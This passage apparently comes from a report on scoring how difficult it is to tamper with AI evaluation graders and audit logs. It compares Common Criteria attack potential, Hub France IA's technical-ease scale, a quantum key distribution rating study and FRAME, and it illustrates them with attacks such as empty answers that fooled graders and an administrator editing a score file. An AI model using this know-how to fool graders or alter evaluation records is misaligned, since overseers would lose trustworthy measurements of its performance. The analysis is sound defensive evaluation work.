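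Frequent changes to a grader could also help the defender. If the evaluator replaces the grader every month, an attack that takes two months to develop may be useless by the time it is ready. But Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) note in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others, and the empty answers worked on models from several companies. An evaluator should test whether old attacks still work on the new grader before counting the change as protection.

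### Rating schemes adapted for AI

Some proposals avoid the learned parts. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), presented one for AI systems in general. It applies conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to AI-specific assets, while other methods concentrate on exploiting the model itself. For assets such as stored weights, the five premises hold about as well as for other software. But a grader could pass such tests and still accept a colon as a correct answer, unless the profile also covers manipulation through ordinary inputs.

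Berghoff and colleagues, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, regard the cost of a successful attack as the most important measure of how realistic it is. They say that this cost depends on:

- how much the attacker has to manipulate
- how far they can automate the work
- whether they must be physically present
- whether the attack has to work outside a laboratory

Cost is a good criterion for learned systems because it can include failed attempts, as c/p (the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success) does. It also allows comparison with attacks that avoid the model. If fooling a grader costs $30 and bribing an administrator costs $50,000, an attacker would choose to fool the grader. But Berghoff and colleagues give no figures or scale, and a single figure would hide the difference between an insider's cost and an outsider's.

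Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) gives a scale that is closer to attack potential. It rates five criteria from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy) and takes their average:

technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5.

The result is rounded to a whole number. The document calls its method subjective and warns that the time values are especially likely to become outdated, since an attack that took a day three years ago may take less time now.

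Kumar, Mazzoncini and colleagues (2020) went further in *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* and left time out, scoring only the other four Common Criteria factors and lowering the thresholds to match. They studied quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share secret keys, and compared two ways of exploiting the same weakness in a light detector. One required an expert and custom equipment and scored 26. The other used a simple external laser and scored 14. Because attacks on the same weakness can score so differently, analysts should rate attack paths rather than weaknesses.

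Applying these methods to the same four attacks gives quite different results. The ratings for technical ease are illustrative.

| Attack | Common Criteria | Technical ease | Without elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert extracts the signing key in a month | 25, Beyond High | 1.6, rounds to 2 | 21, Beyond High |
| Proficient person does it in a week with AI help | 19, Moderate | 2.0 | 18, High |
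| Lone expert works for over six months with public information | 25, Beyond High | 2.2, rounds to 2 | 6, Basic |
| Administrator edits a score in an unprotected file | 0, Basic | 2.6, rounds to 3 | 0, Basic |

After rounding, the first three attacks have the same technical ease score. The last one scores as easy for attackers in general, because four easy criteria outweigh the need for an administrator's access, but it may be impossible for an outsider without that access.

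Leaving out time makes the lone expert's attack look trivial, although time was its main obstacle. Kumar and colleagues had good reason to omit it because they were testing a laboratory system, which had no product update cycle and no realistic limit on how long an attacker could have access to it. They say that ratings of products in real use should include time. Their study is therefore a poor precedent for dropping time from AI ratings simply because it is hard to estimate.

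A fourth method includes the success rate. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, use a questionnaire to score how feasible each attack is for a particular attacker and how much damage it would do. They then estimate its success rate from published experiments on similar systems. In simplified form,

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact.

Feasibility starts as the product of several factors, so one missing requirement can reduce the risk to zero. This avoids the problem with averaging. (The printed formula for impact makes the value fall as damage becomes more severe, the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone using it should check it first.)

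FRAME's use of published success rates is a weakness as well as a strength. More than half of the publications in its dataset concern computer vision, but the results for JEV show that an attack's success rate can vary widely between tasks. A check of 50 records that a language model had extracted from the publications gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. FRAME also treats the success rate as a fixed part of the likelihood. Other things being equal, an attack that works 1% of the time is rated a hundredth as risky as one that always works, even if the attacker can try 299 times for $30.

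FRAME also measures risk, which combines effort with damage. The earlier *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) has the same limitation for assessing how hard tampering is. It used experts' rankings of attack attributes to give each attack a severity score. Either method could give a low score to a log that few people rely on, even if anyone could rewrite it.

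None of these schemes has a reported validation on tampering with AI evaluations or audit logs. Shapira and colleagues come closest to a general validation. They tested FRAME on six applications, including email security and the scoring of customer feedback, and report that its results agreed well with experts' judgements. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than a measured attack, since experts can share a mistaken idea of what is difficult. Kumar and colleagues carried out parts of their attacks in a laboratory, where the attack with the higher rating failed and the other succeeded. That supports the order of the two ratings, but two attacks on one quantum device can't show what a score of 14 would mean for a model that grades exams.
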